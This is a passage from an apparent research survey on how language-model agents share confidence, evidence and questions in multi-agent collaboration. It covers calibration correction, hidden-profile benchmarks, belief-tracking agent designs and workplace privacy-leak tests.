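This gives 0.5 + (0.24 − 0.20)/0.8 = 0.55. In practice nobody knows *c* and *λ*, so Shi and colleagues train a small program to correct the report. It learns from the raw and previous reports in many past conversations to predict which action turned out to be correct. The partner then receives the corrected report, and the program for the next round learns from that. The program needs only the raw report to correct overconfidence, but it also needs the previous report to undo deference.

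Shi and colleagues prove that this recovers the proper belief in the chained-parity task, under several assumptions:

- The previous report was correct, or an earlier correction has already fixed it.
- After any given previous report, the speaker states different numbers for different beliefs. If it says "90%" whatever it has seen, no correction can recover what it knew.
- There are enough past conversations with known answers, and the speaker still distorts its reports in the same way.
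- The program is flexible enough to represent the right correction, and its training rewards accurate probabilities.

### Small transformers in a maze

Shi and colleagues then moved to a less artificial task from *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025). Two agents must get from the top left to the bottom right of a six-by-six maze. Each has a map with half the cells hidden, and together the maps show the whole maze. Before every step, the agents exchange messages for four rounds, then make the move that the last speaker considers best. Only one path is correct, and a single wrong move ends the attempt.

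In the first set of experiments, Shi and colleagues used small transformers as agents and trained them on about two million examples of correct moves. They trained a new network from scratch for each round, on its own half of the map and the message from the previous round, so any improvement between rounds had to come from the messages. The share of solved mazes rose steadily over the four rounds when the networks exchanged probabilities, but not when they exchanged actions.

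In one position, the correct move was down, but the first network gave 49% to right and 39% to down. An action-only message would have been "right". The second network, which could see other cells, gave 89% to down, and the next two raised it to 99%. Such positions were uncommon. For all the other moves in that maze, two rounds were enough, because one of the agents could work out the correct move from its own map.

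Shi and colleagues next deliberately distorted the networks' reports. With miscalibrated confidence, success fell from round to round instead of rising, and it also fell when they added deference. A correction that used only the current report recovered much of the loss from miscalibrated confidence, although its small errors added up over the rounds. When the reports had both distortions, a correction that also used the previous report restored nearly all of the original performance. This test is favourable because the researchers added a distortion they already knew could be reversed.

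### Pretrained language models in the same maze

The harder test used four OpenAI models with no special training on these mazes: GPT-5, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. The models could reason for up to 2,048 tokens before answering. Each team attempted 30 mazes ten times. The correction program learned from 100 other mazes.

| Message to the partner | Result |
|---|---|
| Action-only: the chosen move | The baseline |
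| Verbalized: a probability for each move, written by the model | Slightly better than actions for GPT-4.1-mini, and similar or worse for the other three |
| Sampled: the model answers ten times, and the message gives the share of answers for each move | Better than verbalized for GPT-4.1-mini and about the same for GPT-5.4-nano, the only two models tested |
| Corrected: verbalized probabilities after correction | At least twice the success of raw verbalized probabilities after four rounds, for all four models |
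| The model's full response | Close to zero success for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano |

Asking an agent to add probabilities to its messages is therefore not enough. Sampling measures a model's uncertainty more directly, but it needs ten answers per message and did not reliably help. GPT-5.4-nano's sampled probabilities were too high in most cases where its ten answers differed.

The poor result for full responses is surprising, because they contain more information than four probabilities and GPT-5.4-nano could solve over 85% of the mazes when it saw the whole map. Shi and colleagues suggest that long or noisy messages are hard for the receiver to use. The prompt also told the agents to hurry, which may have made them read less carefully.

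In these mazes, the correct move is down or right 97% of the time, so a trained correction can improve many reports just by shifting probability away from up and left. Shi and colleagues tested this by comparing the trained correction with a simple rule that replaced any report favouring up or left with 50% down and 50% right. For GPT-5.4-nano, the rule worked about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better after several rounds, which is the best sign that some of the detail in the reported probabilities was useful.

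The comparison with action-only teams is also uneven because those teams received no correction, although a similar rule could have replaced their proposals to go up or left. The correction also changes the final report, from which the team takes its move, so some of the gain may come from a better last decision rather than a better conversation. The corrected teams still did far worse than the small transformers trained on mazes. The experiment shows that correction helps these models, but it does not show that pretrained agents sharing corrected probabilities do better than those sharing equally well-corrected actions.

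### How well calibrated are current models?

The models in the maze are not the strongest available, but newer ones can also be badly overconfident. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra how likely it was to resolve each of 100 open conjectures in geometry. It gave an average probability of 62% and succeeded about 10% of the time. Still, it usually gave a higher probability to a conjecture that it went on to resolve than to one that it did not. Adjusting the probabilities can largely fix this sort of error, because their order is already mostly right.

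A partner learns less from a model's stated confidence when the model is nearly always certain. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in its answers to research questions and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried among other material. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and two were better calibrated than the human tester. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones, so a developer has to measure calibration separately for each model.

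Conversation can make the problem worse. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tracked agents' confidence on a 100-point scale during group discussions. Confidence rose by 5.5 points in discussions that ended with the right answer and by 10.5 points in those that ended with a wrong one. Agents that settled on a wrong answer were nearly 90% confident at the end.

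Telling agents to defer less may also make them less receptive to good information. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) summarises a test of 23 models in which measures that protected a model from its peers' mistakes generally also made it less willing to accept their correct answers. The correction program avoids this trade-off in principle because it subtracts only the part of a report that echoes the previous speaker.

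### Training agents to send and use confidence

Correction after the fact leaves the agents themselves unchanged. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, instead trained agents based on Qwen3-8B to estimate how likely their own answers are to be correct, and to make use of a partner's estimate. In one setup, the first agent researches part of a question and hands over its answer, the supporting evidence and a probability. The second agent does more research and answers the full question. In another, the second agent reviews the first one's solution to a mathematics problem. The researchers then changed only the probability in the message:

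| Probability sent to the second agent | Accuracy on research questions | Accuracy on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| The first agent's trained estimate | 59.0% | 78.7% |
| Hidden | 50.0% | 77.4% |
| A random number | 49.3% | 73.1% |
| None, in a team trained without probabilities | 47.5% | 72.9% |

This is stronger evidence than the maze provides that a partner can use a stated belief, because the answer and the evidence in the message stayed the same. When the first agent reported low confidence, the second searched more or revised the answer more often. The drop when the confidence number is hidden may overstate how useful the number is on research questions, since the second agent had learned to rely on it. On mathematics, the second agent did fairly well without the number, presumably because it could check the solution itself, but a random number misled it.

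Accuracy also depended on how agents produced the probability. Fan and colleagues read it directly from the model's internal scores for two special tokens. When they had the agents write it as text instead, accuracy on the research questions fell to 50.0%, which fits the weak results for verbalized probabilities in the maze. Sharing badly calibrated probabilities can also be worse than sharing none. In a third setup, where the second agent combined reports from two others, removing the main part of the calibration training lowered accuracy to 51.8%, below the 54.8% of a team that sent no probabilities.

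Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, that calibrated speakers are not enough, because listeners may ignore or misuse their confidence. In a simple model of debate where identical agents weight all answers equally, an agent's average belief in the correct answer does not change between rounds. Giving more weight to confident answers can move the group towards the truth if those answers are more likely to be correct. Zhu and colleagues trained agents to state their own confidence and respond to other agents' confidence. Combined with more varied starting answers, this training beat ordinary debate and majority voting on six sets of questions.

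### Reading the evidence behind a number

In Shi and colleagues' experiments, agents state beliefs about which action is correct, not about what their partners know, want or believe. The results are therefore not evidence that sharing inferred mental states improves teamwork. The experiments test what a message contains and whether its numbers are reliable.

An agent needs to model its partner when it receives a report. To learn anything from Bob's 0.55, Alice has to infer what he saw that led him to say it. Her conclusion that his bit is −1 is a first-order inference about what he knows. If Bob tends to defer, she also has to recognise that part of his number reflects her own opinion. The correction program does some of this for her by learning what a speaker's "90%" has usually meant after a partner's "60%", but it has no information about the maze in front of the agents or what either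 of them has seen. The small transformers had another advantage, since each one trained on real messages from the previous network and could learn to interpret them.

Pretrained agents have to make this inference from the prompt alone, and they may do it badly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when updating beliefs within a prompt, although models with suitable software tools could already handle complex updates. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models' updates became less Bayesian as an interaction went on, which is a problem when each round of an exchange builds on the last.

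*Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* comes closest to testing whether a model can infer the evidence behind a partner's behaviour, though it used an opponent in a card game and an older model, Llama-3.1-70B. The model had to estimate the opponent's cards from how the opponent played. Its updates were three to six times too large and almost unrelated to the strength of the evidence (a correlation of about 0.06). It gave the opponent a 17% chance of holding a very weak hand, when the correct figure was 66%. An agent that interprets its partner's behaviour this poorly would gain little from the partner stating an exact belief such as "0.55".

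## When must agents send evidence or ask a question instead of stating a belief?

A partner can learn more from a stated probability than from a proposed action, as Shi and colleagues showed, but only if the probability depends on what the sender has seen. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen describe a case where it doesn't. One agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. The order and the delivery are independent, and each is equally likely to be either type. Whatever they have seen, both agents should report a 50% chance of a match. Exchanging these reports, even repeatedly, doesn't help them find out whether the connectors match, because both numbers stay at 50%. They can find out by telling each other the connector types.

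Correcting the agents' calibration would not help either, since both reports are already right. Chu and Shen therefore separate three requirements for useful communication. Sufficiency means the form of the message can convey what the team needs to know. Selection means the sender picks out the relevant evidence. Utilization means the receiver reasons correctly from what it receives. The connector reports are insufficient, so better selection or utilization could not fix them.

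### How much a probability leaves out

Chu and Shen measure this with logarithmic loss, a penalty of −log *p* for a forecaster who gave probability *p* to what actually happened. A forecaster who was certain and right pays nothing, and one who said 50% pays log 2, or about 0.69. The reporting loss is the extra penalty that even an ideal forecaster must expect after hearing every agent's exact probability instead of seeing the evidence:

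$$\Delta_P = R^{*}(P^{*}) - R^{*}(U) = I\big(Y;\, U \mid S,\, P^{*}\big)$$

Here *Y* is the outcome, *S* is what all agents know, *U* is their private evidence and *P*\* is the set of exact probabilities. *R*\* is the lowest expected penalty achievable with the given information. The right-hand side is the mutual information between the evidence and the outcome for someone who already has the probabilities.

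In the connector case, someone who hears "50%" twice can do no better than 50%, so *R*\*(*P*\*) is log 2. Someone who sees both types knows the answer, so *R*\*(*U*) is 0. The reporting loss is therefore log 2, equal to the initial uncertainty.

For independent sensors the loss is zero. Suppose a machine is as likely to be faulty as not. Three agents all see the result of an inspection that is right 75% of the time, and each also reads a private sensor that is right 70% of the time. The sensors err independently of each other and of the inspection. If *O* stands for odds, the chance of a fault divided by the chance of no fault, the agents can combine their reports exactly:

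$$O_{\text{joint}} = \frac{O_1\, O_2\, O_3}{O_S^{\,2}}$$

Suppose the inspection and two of the three sensors indicate a fault, and the third sensor does not. The inspection alone gives odds of 3 to 1. The two agents whose sensors indicate a fault each report 87.5% (7 to 1), and the third reports 56% (9 to 7). Multiplying their odds gives 63 to 1, or 98%, which is too high because it counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice corrects this and gives 7 to 1, or 87.5%, the same number someone who had seen all four readings would reach. This works because each sensor reading is evidence by itself, whereas a connector type is evidence only when compared with the other connector type.

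Chu and Shen tested three small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-E4B. On the sensor task, pooling the reports of either Qwen model gave the exact joint probability for all 32 patterns of readings. They also extended the connector task so that capacity and temperature ratings had to fit too. All three models got 44 of 60 cases right with pooled probabilities, and all 60 right when a program forwarded the specifications to a final agent. The Qwen models had reported the exact probabilities, so the 16 errors came from sending probabilities instead of specifications. An agent that always predicted a mismatch would do about as well as the pooled probabilities, because 46 of the 64 possible combinations are incompatible under the task's rules.

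In another task, Chu and Shen could set the reporting loss in advance. Across nine settings, Qwen3.5-27B's penalty for pooling probabilities was within 0.020 of the calculated loss. The smaller Qwen model's penalty differed more from the calculated loss because the model misjudged some probabilities and sometimes misread the full evidence.

### Asking before answering

Forwarding every fact is impractical when an agent holds many. In Chu and Shen's lookup task, one agent knows an error code and the other has a manual that lists, for 16 or 64 codes, whether the machine needs service. If the agent with the manual must send its message without knowing the code, the message has to cover every code, so its length in bits grows in proportion to the number of entries. If the other agent asks first, it can name one of 64 codes in six bits, and the answer takes one more.

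The researchers limited the messages in each case to 64 tokens in total:

| What the agents do | Qwen3.5-9B, correct out of 100 | Qwen3.5-27B, correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pool their probabilities | 52 | 52 |
| Choose which entries to send, without knowing the code | 66 | 69 |
| Let a program send as many entries as fit | 74 | 74 |
| Ask for the code's entry first | 100 | 100 |

The program could fit seven entries, and these included the right one in only 29 cases. Models that chose for themselves sent even fewer. When the agent with the manual knew the code from the start, one message was enough for a perfect score, so the missing question explains the gap.

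A shorter notation also closed it. Written in hexadecimal, a whole 64-entry manual and the error code took at most 33 tokens, and Qwen3.5-27B then answered all 50 sampled cases correctly without anyone asking first. An agent therefore needs to ask when the evidence is too long to send whole. Asking also takes more computation, because each turn requires another call to the model. In the 64-token test, the larger Qwen model used about 12,200 tokens per case when it asked first, most of them for reasoning, and 4,700 when the program sent entries.

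### When the evidence arrives and the answer is still wrong

Chu and Shen then enlarged the manual to 1,024 entries and allowed 256 tokens for messages, enough to send the whole manual in hexadecimal. Qwen3.5-27B received every entry but answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. With eight times as much room to reason, it answered all 25. The model had made the three errors because it failed to use entries it already had, so more communication would not have fixed them.

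Gemma did no better on the lookup task when it could ask questions. It answered 35 of 50 cases correctly with a question-and-answer exchange and 37 when a program sent entries. The agent that knew the code failed to pass it on in 32 of the 50 exchanges, usually because it sent an empty message. The final agent answered correctly in all 16 cases where it received both the code and the right entry. On the sensor task, Gemma gave three invalid answers despite having all the readings.

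The smaller Qwen model also sometimes left out the code. Across all message limits, it made 18 errors in exchanges where agents took turns. In all 18, the code never reached the final agent. That agent was guessing, but it still gave a probability of 0% or 100% in 17 of them.

These experiments isolate each requirement well, but under artificial conditions. The tasks have exact answers, the agents know how likely each piece of evidence is, and software copies the facts they select, so no agent can misquote them. In an ordinary discussion, agents write in their own words and may not realise that the others don't know a fact they hold.

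### The hidden-profile problem

Psychologists have studied this difficulty in human groups since the 1980s with hidden-profile tasks. In these tasks, the facts everyone knows favour a wrong option, and members can identify the right one only by pooling what each of them alone knows. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) summarise evidence that groups mostly discuss what all members already know, and that they find the right answer less often than groups whose members all have the full information.

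Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, turned this into HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks for language-model agents. In one, four agents choose between evacuating to West City, East Town or North Hill. All of them know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one thing that the others don't:

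- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

Together, these facts suggest that neither the bridge nor the tunnel is safe, which leaves North Hill and its driveway. As with the connectors, the private facts matter in combination. An agent that knows only about the dam has little reason to change its opinion of West City, so the others would learn almost nothing about the dam from that opinion.

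Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro pooled facts best, reaching 67.1%, but it reached 98.1% when it had them all from the start. Li, Naito and Shirado had GPT-4.1 generate most of the tasks and kept those that its agents usually solved with all the facts and rarely solved without them. This filter ensured that agents would start out wrong, but not that discussion would fail to correct them. On three of the tasks, discussion raised human groups' accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

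To find out whether agents failed to share facts or failed to use them, the researchers changed the discussion on 18 tasks:

| Form of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises every round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents exchange facts and doubts, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent must disclose all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

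The last row shows that these agents could use the facts once they had them, so the main failure was in choosing which facts to share. Sharing every fact is easy here because each agent holds only a handful. The exchange in the third row is more realistic for larger tasks. In each of two rounds, every agent gives one or two relevant facts and one reason the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then summarizes the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting.

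Milder measures helped less. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups were right 23.3% of the time by default, 36.7% when the prompt mentioned that others might have different information, and 46.7% when it told them to share everything. Longer discussions did not reliably help, since accuracy fell to 13.3% when they ran for 20 rounds instead of 15.

### Do newer models share what they know?

Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, ran HiddenBench with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and two older small models. After two rounds of discussion, the groups' majority votes were right in only 24% to 32% of cases, although the same models were right in 62% to 90% when given all the facts. The discussions may even have done harm, since for all three models, a separate call that decided from the transcript alone did worse than one that got no notes.

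A text search found that DeepSeek's agents stated less than 2% of their private facts in full. That figure probably understates what they shared, because the search misses paraphrases and the prompt asked for only one or two sentences. Telling agents to state their evidence before recommending anything raised the accuracy of answers based on the transcript by 25 points for Llama 3.1 8B, but had no clear effect for Qwen2.5-7B.

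Agents can also choose evidence that suits their opinion. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents could reveal at most one private clue per round. Reasoning models tended to disclose clues that supported their own answer and withhold those that contradicted it. Greater reasoning ability may therefore not help a team much when its members argue for their own answers.

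In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave HiddenBench groups eight rounds and got much better results, with Qwen3.8-27B scoring 67.4% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 71.5%. Imel and colleagues had switched off their DeepSeek model's reasoning and allowed only two rounds, so the low scores in their study may be due as much to the set-up as to the model.

Ruan and colleagues then told each agent to consider privately what evidence the others might know or lack and what they might believe, and to use this to decide what to ask or share. Scores rose to 75.3% and 79.2%. This is one of the more direct signs that first-order theory of mind can help a team pool its evidence. But the instruction also included suggestions to ask targeted questions and supply missing facts, which might have helped even if the agents hadn't considered what the others knew or believed.

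### Telling agents to ask

Asking is also linked to success in tasks where each of two agents has half of a puzzle. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 32 such tasks, which a single agent could usually solve when it had both halves. The weakest models succeeded about half as often when working in pairs, while stronger models' success fell less. Pairs that failed were less likely to have asked each other for a specific fact, especially in puzzles where an answer had to satisfy several constraints.

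The researchers added four instructions to the prompt, telling agents to make only claims they could trace to a source, ask their partner for the specific facts they lacked, combine both views before committing, and recompute an answer before accepting it. Together, these recovered 38% of the lost performance. The figure fell to 18% without the instruction to ask and to 10% without the instruction to recompute. The margins of error are about ±13 to 15 points, so the order of importance is uncertain. The result suggests that asking works best when agents also check what they hear.

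In Babu and colleagues' method, a separate program decides when to ask the agents for evidence. After every message, each agent reports a probability for each possible answer, and the program reads these reports along with the discussion. The simplest version of the program follows fixed rules. If the agents disagree, it asks the one furthest from the group to explain its evidence. If they repeat themselves, it asks the agent that has spoken least for a fact that nobody has mentioned. On tasks like those in HiddenBench, the method was more accurate than fixed turn-taking across 12 models. It takes a lot of computation, because the program checks each choice by trying out the alternatives and measuring how the agents' beliefs would change. But it can use stated beliefs even when they give little information about the answer. For example, if two agents both report 50%, that is a good reason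 to ask which connectors they saw.

### Private facts can mislead too

HiddenBench may encourage the wrong rule for selecting evidence. Its private facts always point to the right answer, so an agent could do well by trusting facts that few other agents know. Imel and colleagues built a second set of tasks, CrossProfile, and varied which agents held the useful facts and which held true but misleading ones. All agents stated everything they knew, and a program then kept only some of the facts for a final decision.

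When the useful facts were private and the misleading ones shared, keeping the facts that the fewest agents had stated led to the right decision 90% to 97% of the time. When the useful facts were shared and the misleading ones private, accuracy fell to between 18% and 40%. On average, the rule did no better than keeping facts at random. Keeping only relevant facts was also unreliable, because misleading facts are relevant too. Accuracy depended on whether the kept facts, taken together, still favoured the right option.

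Even when every fact was visible, the final decision depended on how many agents had stated each one. The notes listed those agents' names beside each fact. When the useful facts were private and the misleading ones shared, removing the names raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score from 72.8% to 97.2%. Several agents had stated the same fact only because the researchers had given it to all of them, so the repetition added no evidence. Giving it extra weight is the same mistake as counting the machine's inspection three times. An evidence message therefore needs to include each fact's source, so that the receiver can tell three observations from one observation repeated by three agents.

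## How can a model of the partner decide what an agent says, to whom and when?

Sharing evidence helps most when the receiver doesn't already have it. An agent that tracks what each partner knows can leave out what that partner has already heard and avoid revealing what the partner shouldn't learn. CoBel-World uses a model of the partner to decide whether to send a message. ToM-Coach and ToM-Belief use one to choose facts, recipients and channels, and ToMAgent uses one to choose what to say next. In each design, the agent uses its private inference about the partner to shape the message but need not include that inference in it.

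### Speaking only when beliefs or plans clash

*Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents CoBel-World, a system for agents that share a goal, such as carrying ten objects to a bed, but see only their own surroundings. Each agent stores what it knows in short sentences with a fixed format. Alice's own view of the world is a zero-order belief, such as "Alice BELIEVE apple IN bedroom", and her view of what Bob believes is a first-order belief, such as "Alice BELIEVE Bob BELIEVE apple IN bedroom". The format doesn't include higher orders, so Alice keeps no record of what Bob thinks she believes.

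The language model does all the inference. For Alice, it works like this:

1. Before the task, Alice's model proposes sentence patterns, such as "agent BELIEVE object IN room". Bob's model checks them for gaps and formatting errors, and Alice's model revises them.
2. During the task, Alice updates her own beliefs from what she sees and from Bob's messages.
3. She goes through the conversation from Bob's side and lists what he could have learned from it.
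4. She writes a plan for herself. In a separate call, the model takes Bob's role and writes three plans that he might follow.
5. She compares her beliefs and plan with those she attributes to Bob. The model looks for conflicting plans, such as both agents exploring the same room, and for important facts that only one of them has. The prompt tells it to tolerate small differences.
6. If the model expects a serious problem, Alice sends a message. Otherwise she acts without writing.

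Alice's message contains the facts she thinks Bob doesn't know, along with her own plan. For example, she might write that she has explored the whole kitchen, found an apple there and will now take it to the bed. This combines an evidence message with a goal message but leaves out her inference that Bob doesn't know about the apple.

Wang and colleagues model the sequence on a Bayesian filter, which alternates between predicting a hidden state and correcting the prediction with new observations. A Bayesian filter calculates probabilities, as Goel and colleagues' cooking agent did, but CoBel-World's model writes sentences, so Alice's record doesn't distinguish a reliable inference about Bob from a guess.

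The two updates also use different information:

$$b^{0}_t = \mathrm{LLM}\big(R,\, o^{\text{seen}}_t,\, o^{\text{messages}}_t\big), \qquad b^{1}_t = \mathrm{LLM}\big(R,\, o^{\text{messages}}_t\big)$$

Here *b*⁰ stands for Alice's own beliefs, *b*¹ for her beliefs about Bob's beliefs, *R* for the agreed sentence patterns and *o* for what she has seen or read. Only messages change her view of what Bob knows, so if Bob walks past the apple and doesn't mention it, Alice may tell him about it unnecessarily. It is probably worse if she wrongly concludes that Bob knows about the apple, because then she has no reason to write and Bob gets no sign that he is missing anything.

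Wang and colleagues give examples of such failures. Alice once wrote that she would keep exploring an office and carry objects to the bed, and Bob concluded that she believed the bed was in the office. Another time, Alice noted in her reasoning that Bob was last seen in an office but still chose to go there, which is another gap between literal and functional theory of mind. Bob also once told Alice that he planned to put a loaf of bread into an orange.

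### How much CoBel-World saves

Wang and colleagues compared CoBel-World with two earlier designs for language-model agents. In CoELA, agents follow a fixed routine of writing a message and then planning. In CaPo, certain events trigger a discussion of several rounds. The tests were a transport task with a time limit and a set of household tasks, such as setting a table, in which agents received either text descriptions or camera views of their surroundings. These are the results for pairs of GPT-4o agents:

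| | CoELA | CaPo | CoBel-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport: share of objects delivered | 80.7% | 79.4% | 85.1% |
| Transport: tokens in messages | 2,512 | 4,433 | 901 |
| Household, text: steps needed | 60.5 | 59.9 | 52.3 |
| Household, text: tokens in messages | 993 | 11,324 | 314 |
| Household, camera: steps needed | 99.0 | 98.7 | 71.3 |
| Household, camera: tokens in messages | 931 | 7,099 | 290 |

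The headline result is a 64–79% reduction in communication relative to CoELA, which used far fewer tokens than CaPo. The published averages for GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-32B imply a slightly wider range, about 60% to 84%.

The other headline figure, a 4–28% gain in efficiency, combines two measures. The 4% is a rise of about four percentage points in the share of objects delivered, and the 28% is the drop in steps for GPT-4o with camera views. Both gains are measured against the better of the two language-model baselines. Conventional planning software was sometimes a stronger baseline. With Qwen3-32B and camera views, a pair of planners without any language model needed 101.6 steps, compared with 99.3 for CoBel-World.

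"Communication cost" counts only the tokens in messages. It excludes the text Alice's model must generate to update two sets of beliefs, predict two sets of plans and check for conflicts. CoBel-World clearly reduces messaging, which matters if agents have a slow connection or readers with little time, but it may not reduce computation.

Wang and colleagues removed parts of the design one at a time on the household tasks with text descriptions. Agents needed 52 steps with the full design and 55 when they wrote their beliefs in ordinary language. Without the belief updates and predictions, they needed 68, more than either CoELA or CaPo. This is the best evidence that the inferences help. But the removed part also covered the agent's beliefs about the house and its own next moves, so we can't tell how many of the 16 extra steps came from no longer modelling the partner.

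Neither baseline was silent, restricted to action-only messages, or given a simple rule such as "write only when you find something new". Such a rule might eliminate many of the same messages without any theory of mind.

In the transport task, a CoBel-World agent improved results even when its partner used a different design. Two CoELA agents delivered 63% of the objects, a CoELA agent paired with a CoBel-World agent delivered 73%, and two CoBel-World agents delivered 80%.

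### When some partners must not know

Telling a partner something they already know only wastes a message, but telling the wrong colleague something at work can do harm. In *SOTOPIA-TOM*, YS, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can share what others need without revealing what they shouldn't. They used 160 workplace scenarios from eight sectors, including healthcare and finance. Each scenario has three to five agents, who can post publicly or send direct messages to chosen recipients.

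In one scenario, a manager, a human-resources (HR) agent and a finance agent plan layoffs. The HR agent knows which employee is on protected leave and must not reveal it. In an example conversation, the manager asked the finance agent, rather than the HR agent, about layoff policy, and the HR agent named the employee in the public channel.

Every agent receives its private facts, a list of facts it may share, a list it must not share, and a guide to which role is likely to know what. It also has a general objective, from which it must work out what to ask. YS and colleagues compared four ways of preparing each message:

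| Method | What the model does before it speaks |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Pursues its objective, with a reminder to use private channels for sensitive matters |
| Privacy reasoning | Reviews its progress, decides what to offer and ask for, picks a channel and checks the message for secrets |
| ToM-Coach | A separate call rereads everything the agent has seen and writes a short note on what the others want, what they think of the agent and each other, who might be fishing for secrets, and what to do next |
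| ToM-Belief | A separate call reads only the new messages and updates a lasting record of what each partner knows, doesn't know, wants and thinks about the agent |

ToM-Belief's record also lists the facts the agent has shared, the facts it still needs, important moments in the conversation and attempts to extract secrets. The coach keeps no record, so a mistake in one note doesn't carry over to the next, but it has to work everything out again each turn. Both methods then tell the agent to consider the others' minds, offer facts that will encourage them to share in return, and check for leaks.

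A language model, GPT-5.2, judged each conversation on four measures. Sharing is whether agents disclosed permitted facts through the right channel and withheld secrets. Asking is whether they deliberately requested the facts they needed from the right agent. Speed is how early they received those facts. The leak rate is the number of serious leaks divided by the number of private facts. The composite score is

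$$\text{Composite} = \big[\text{sharing} \times \text{asking} \times \text{speed} \times (1-\text{leak rate})\big]^{1/4}$$

| | Plain | Privacy reasoning | ToM-Coach | ToM-Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: composite | 0.153 | 0.275 | 0.319 | 0.402 |
| GPT-4o: leak rate | 9.2% | 8.8% | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick: composite | 0.379 | 0.446 | 0.484 | 0.560 |
| Llama 4 Maverick: leak rate | 24.3% | 17.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% |
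| GPT-5: composite | 0.526 | 0.592 | 0.621 | 0.605 |
| GPT-5: leak rate | 8.1% | 3.8% | 5.5% | 7.6% |

Both theory-of-mind methods beat the plain prompt on the composite score for all six models in the study, and ToM-Belief did best for five of them. The formula exaggerates GPT-4o's rise from 0.153 to 0.402 because a conversation scores zero if nobody asks a proper question or most of the needed facts never arrive, however well the agents do otherwise. Part of the rise comes from having fewer of these zero scores. Applying the formula to GPT-4o's average results on the four measures instead gives about 0.31 for the plain prompt and 0.50 for ToM-Belief, which is still a clear improvement. Across all models, the share of conversations in which agents learned none of what they needed fell from 15.5% to 4.7% with ToM-Belief.

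GPT-5 gained much less. Its best composite score, with ToM-Coach, was only 0.03 above its score with privacy reasoning, and it leaked less with privacy reasoning than with either theory-of-mind method. This may be because the theory-of-mind prompt tells agents to share actively and "not to be maximally cautious". An agent that already handles the conversation well may benefit less from encouragement to share than from a reminder to check for secrets.

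A leak rate can also be low because agents barely spoke. DeepSeek-R1's leak rate was just 1.5% with the plain prompt, but its conversations averaged about four messages across the four methods because the model often broke the required format.

### Agents rarely ask

Asking was the weakest measure for nearly every combination of model and method, with scores between 0.13 and 0.32. In about 80% of the failures, the agent never asked for the fact. In the rest, it asked the wrong agent or used the wrong channel. Agents did most of their learning in the first four rounds, although conversations averaged 18. After that, they tended to repeat themselves instead of returning to what they still didn't know.

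The measure makes some of these results look worse than they were, because it counts only deliberate questions and gives an agent no credit for facts that a colleague volunteers. GPT-5's agents scored between 0.93 and 0.99 for speed, which means they usually had most of the facts they needed within the first few rounds. They had little reason to ask, so their low scores for asking, 0.22 to 0.29, don't show that they lacked information. GPT-4o's agents scored only 0.16 for speed with the plain prompt, so they often needed to ask and didn't.

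In a small comparison, groups of three people played the roles in five of the scenarios. They scored 0.78 for asking, leaked nothing and reached a composite score of 0.84. They were slower than GPT-5 at getting the facts, scoring 0.67 for speed. Five scenarios are too few for a precise comparison, but the results suggest that it is possible to ask questions often without leaking information.

### Do notes about others help more than notes about oneself?

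ToM-Belief gives an agent an extra model call every turn and a lasting record of the conversation. Either could help without any theory of mind, as the written belief state may have done in Li and colleagues' bomb-defusal game. To test this, YS and colleagues gave GPT-4o agents a record with the same structure, length limit and updates, changing only the entries about other agents' minds, which they replaced with entries about the agent's own next steps, obstacles and strategy.

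| GPT-4o | Plain prompt | Notes about own plans | ToM-Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 0.153 | 0.329 | 0.402 |
| Sharing | 0.438 | 0.472 | 0.542 |
| Asking | 0.153 | 0.332 | 0.274 |
| Speed | 0.159 | 0.315 | 0.447 |
| Leak rate | 9.2% | 7.1% | 2.7% |

Most studies of partner models lack this kind of control. Notes about the agent's own plans produced about 70% of the gain in the composite score, so most of ToM-Belief's advantage over the plain prompt has little to do with modelling partners. The remaining 30% is better evidence for theory of mind, which seems to help agents decide what to share. On the separate measures, agents with notes about others shared more of the right facts and leaked much less. To decide whether a message is safe to send, an agent has to consider who will read it and what they already know.

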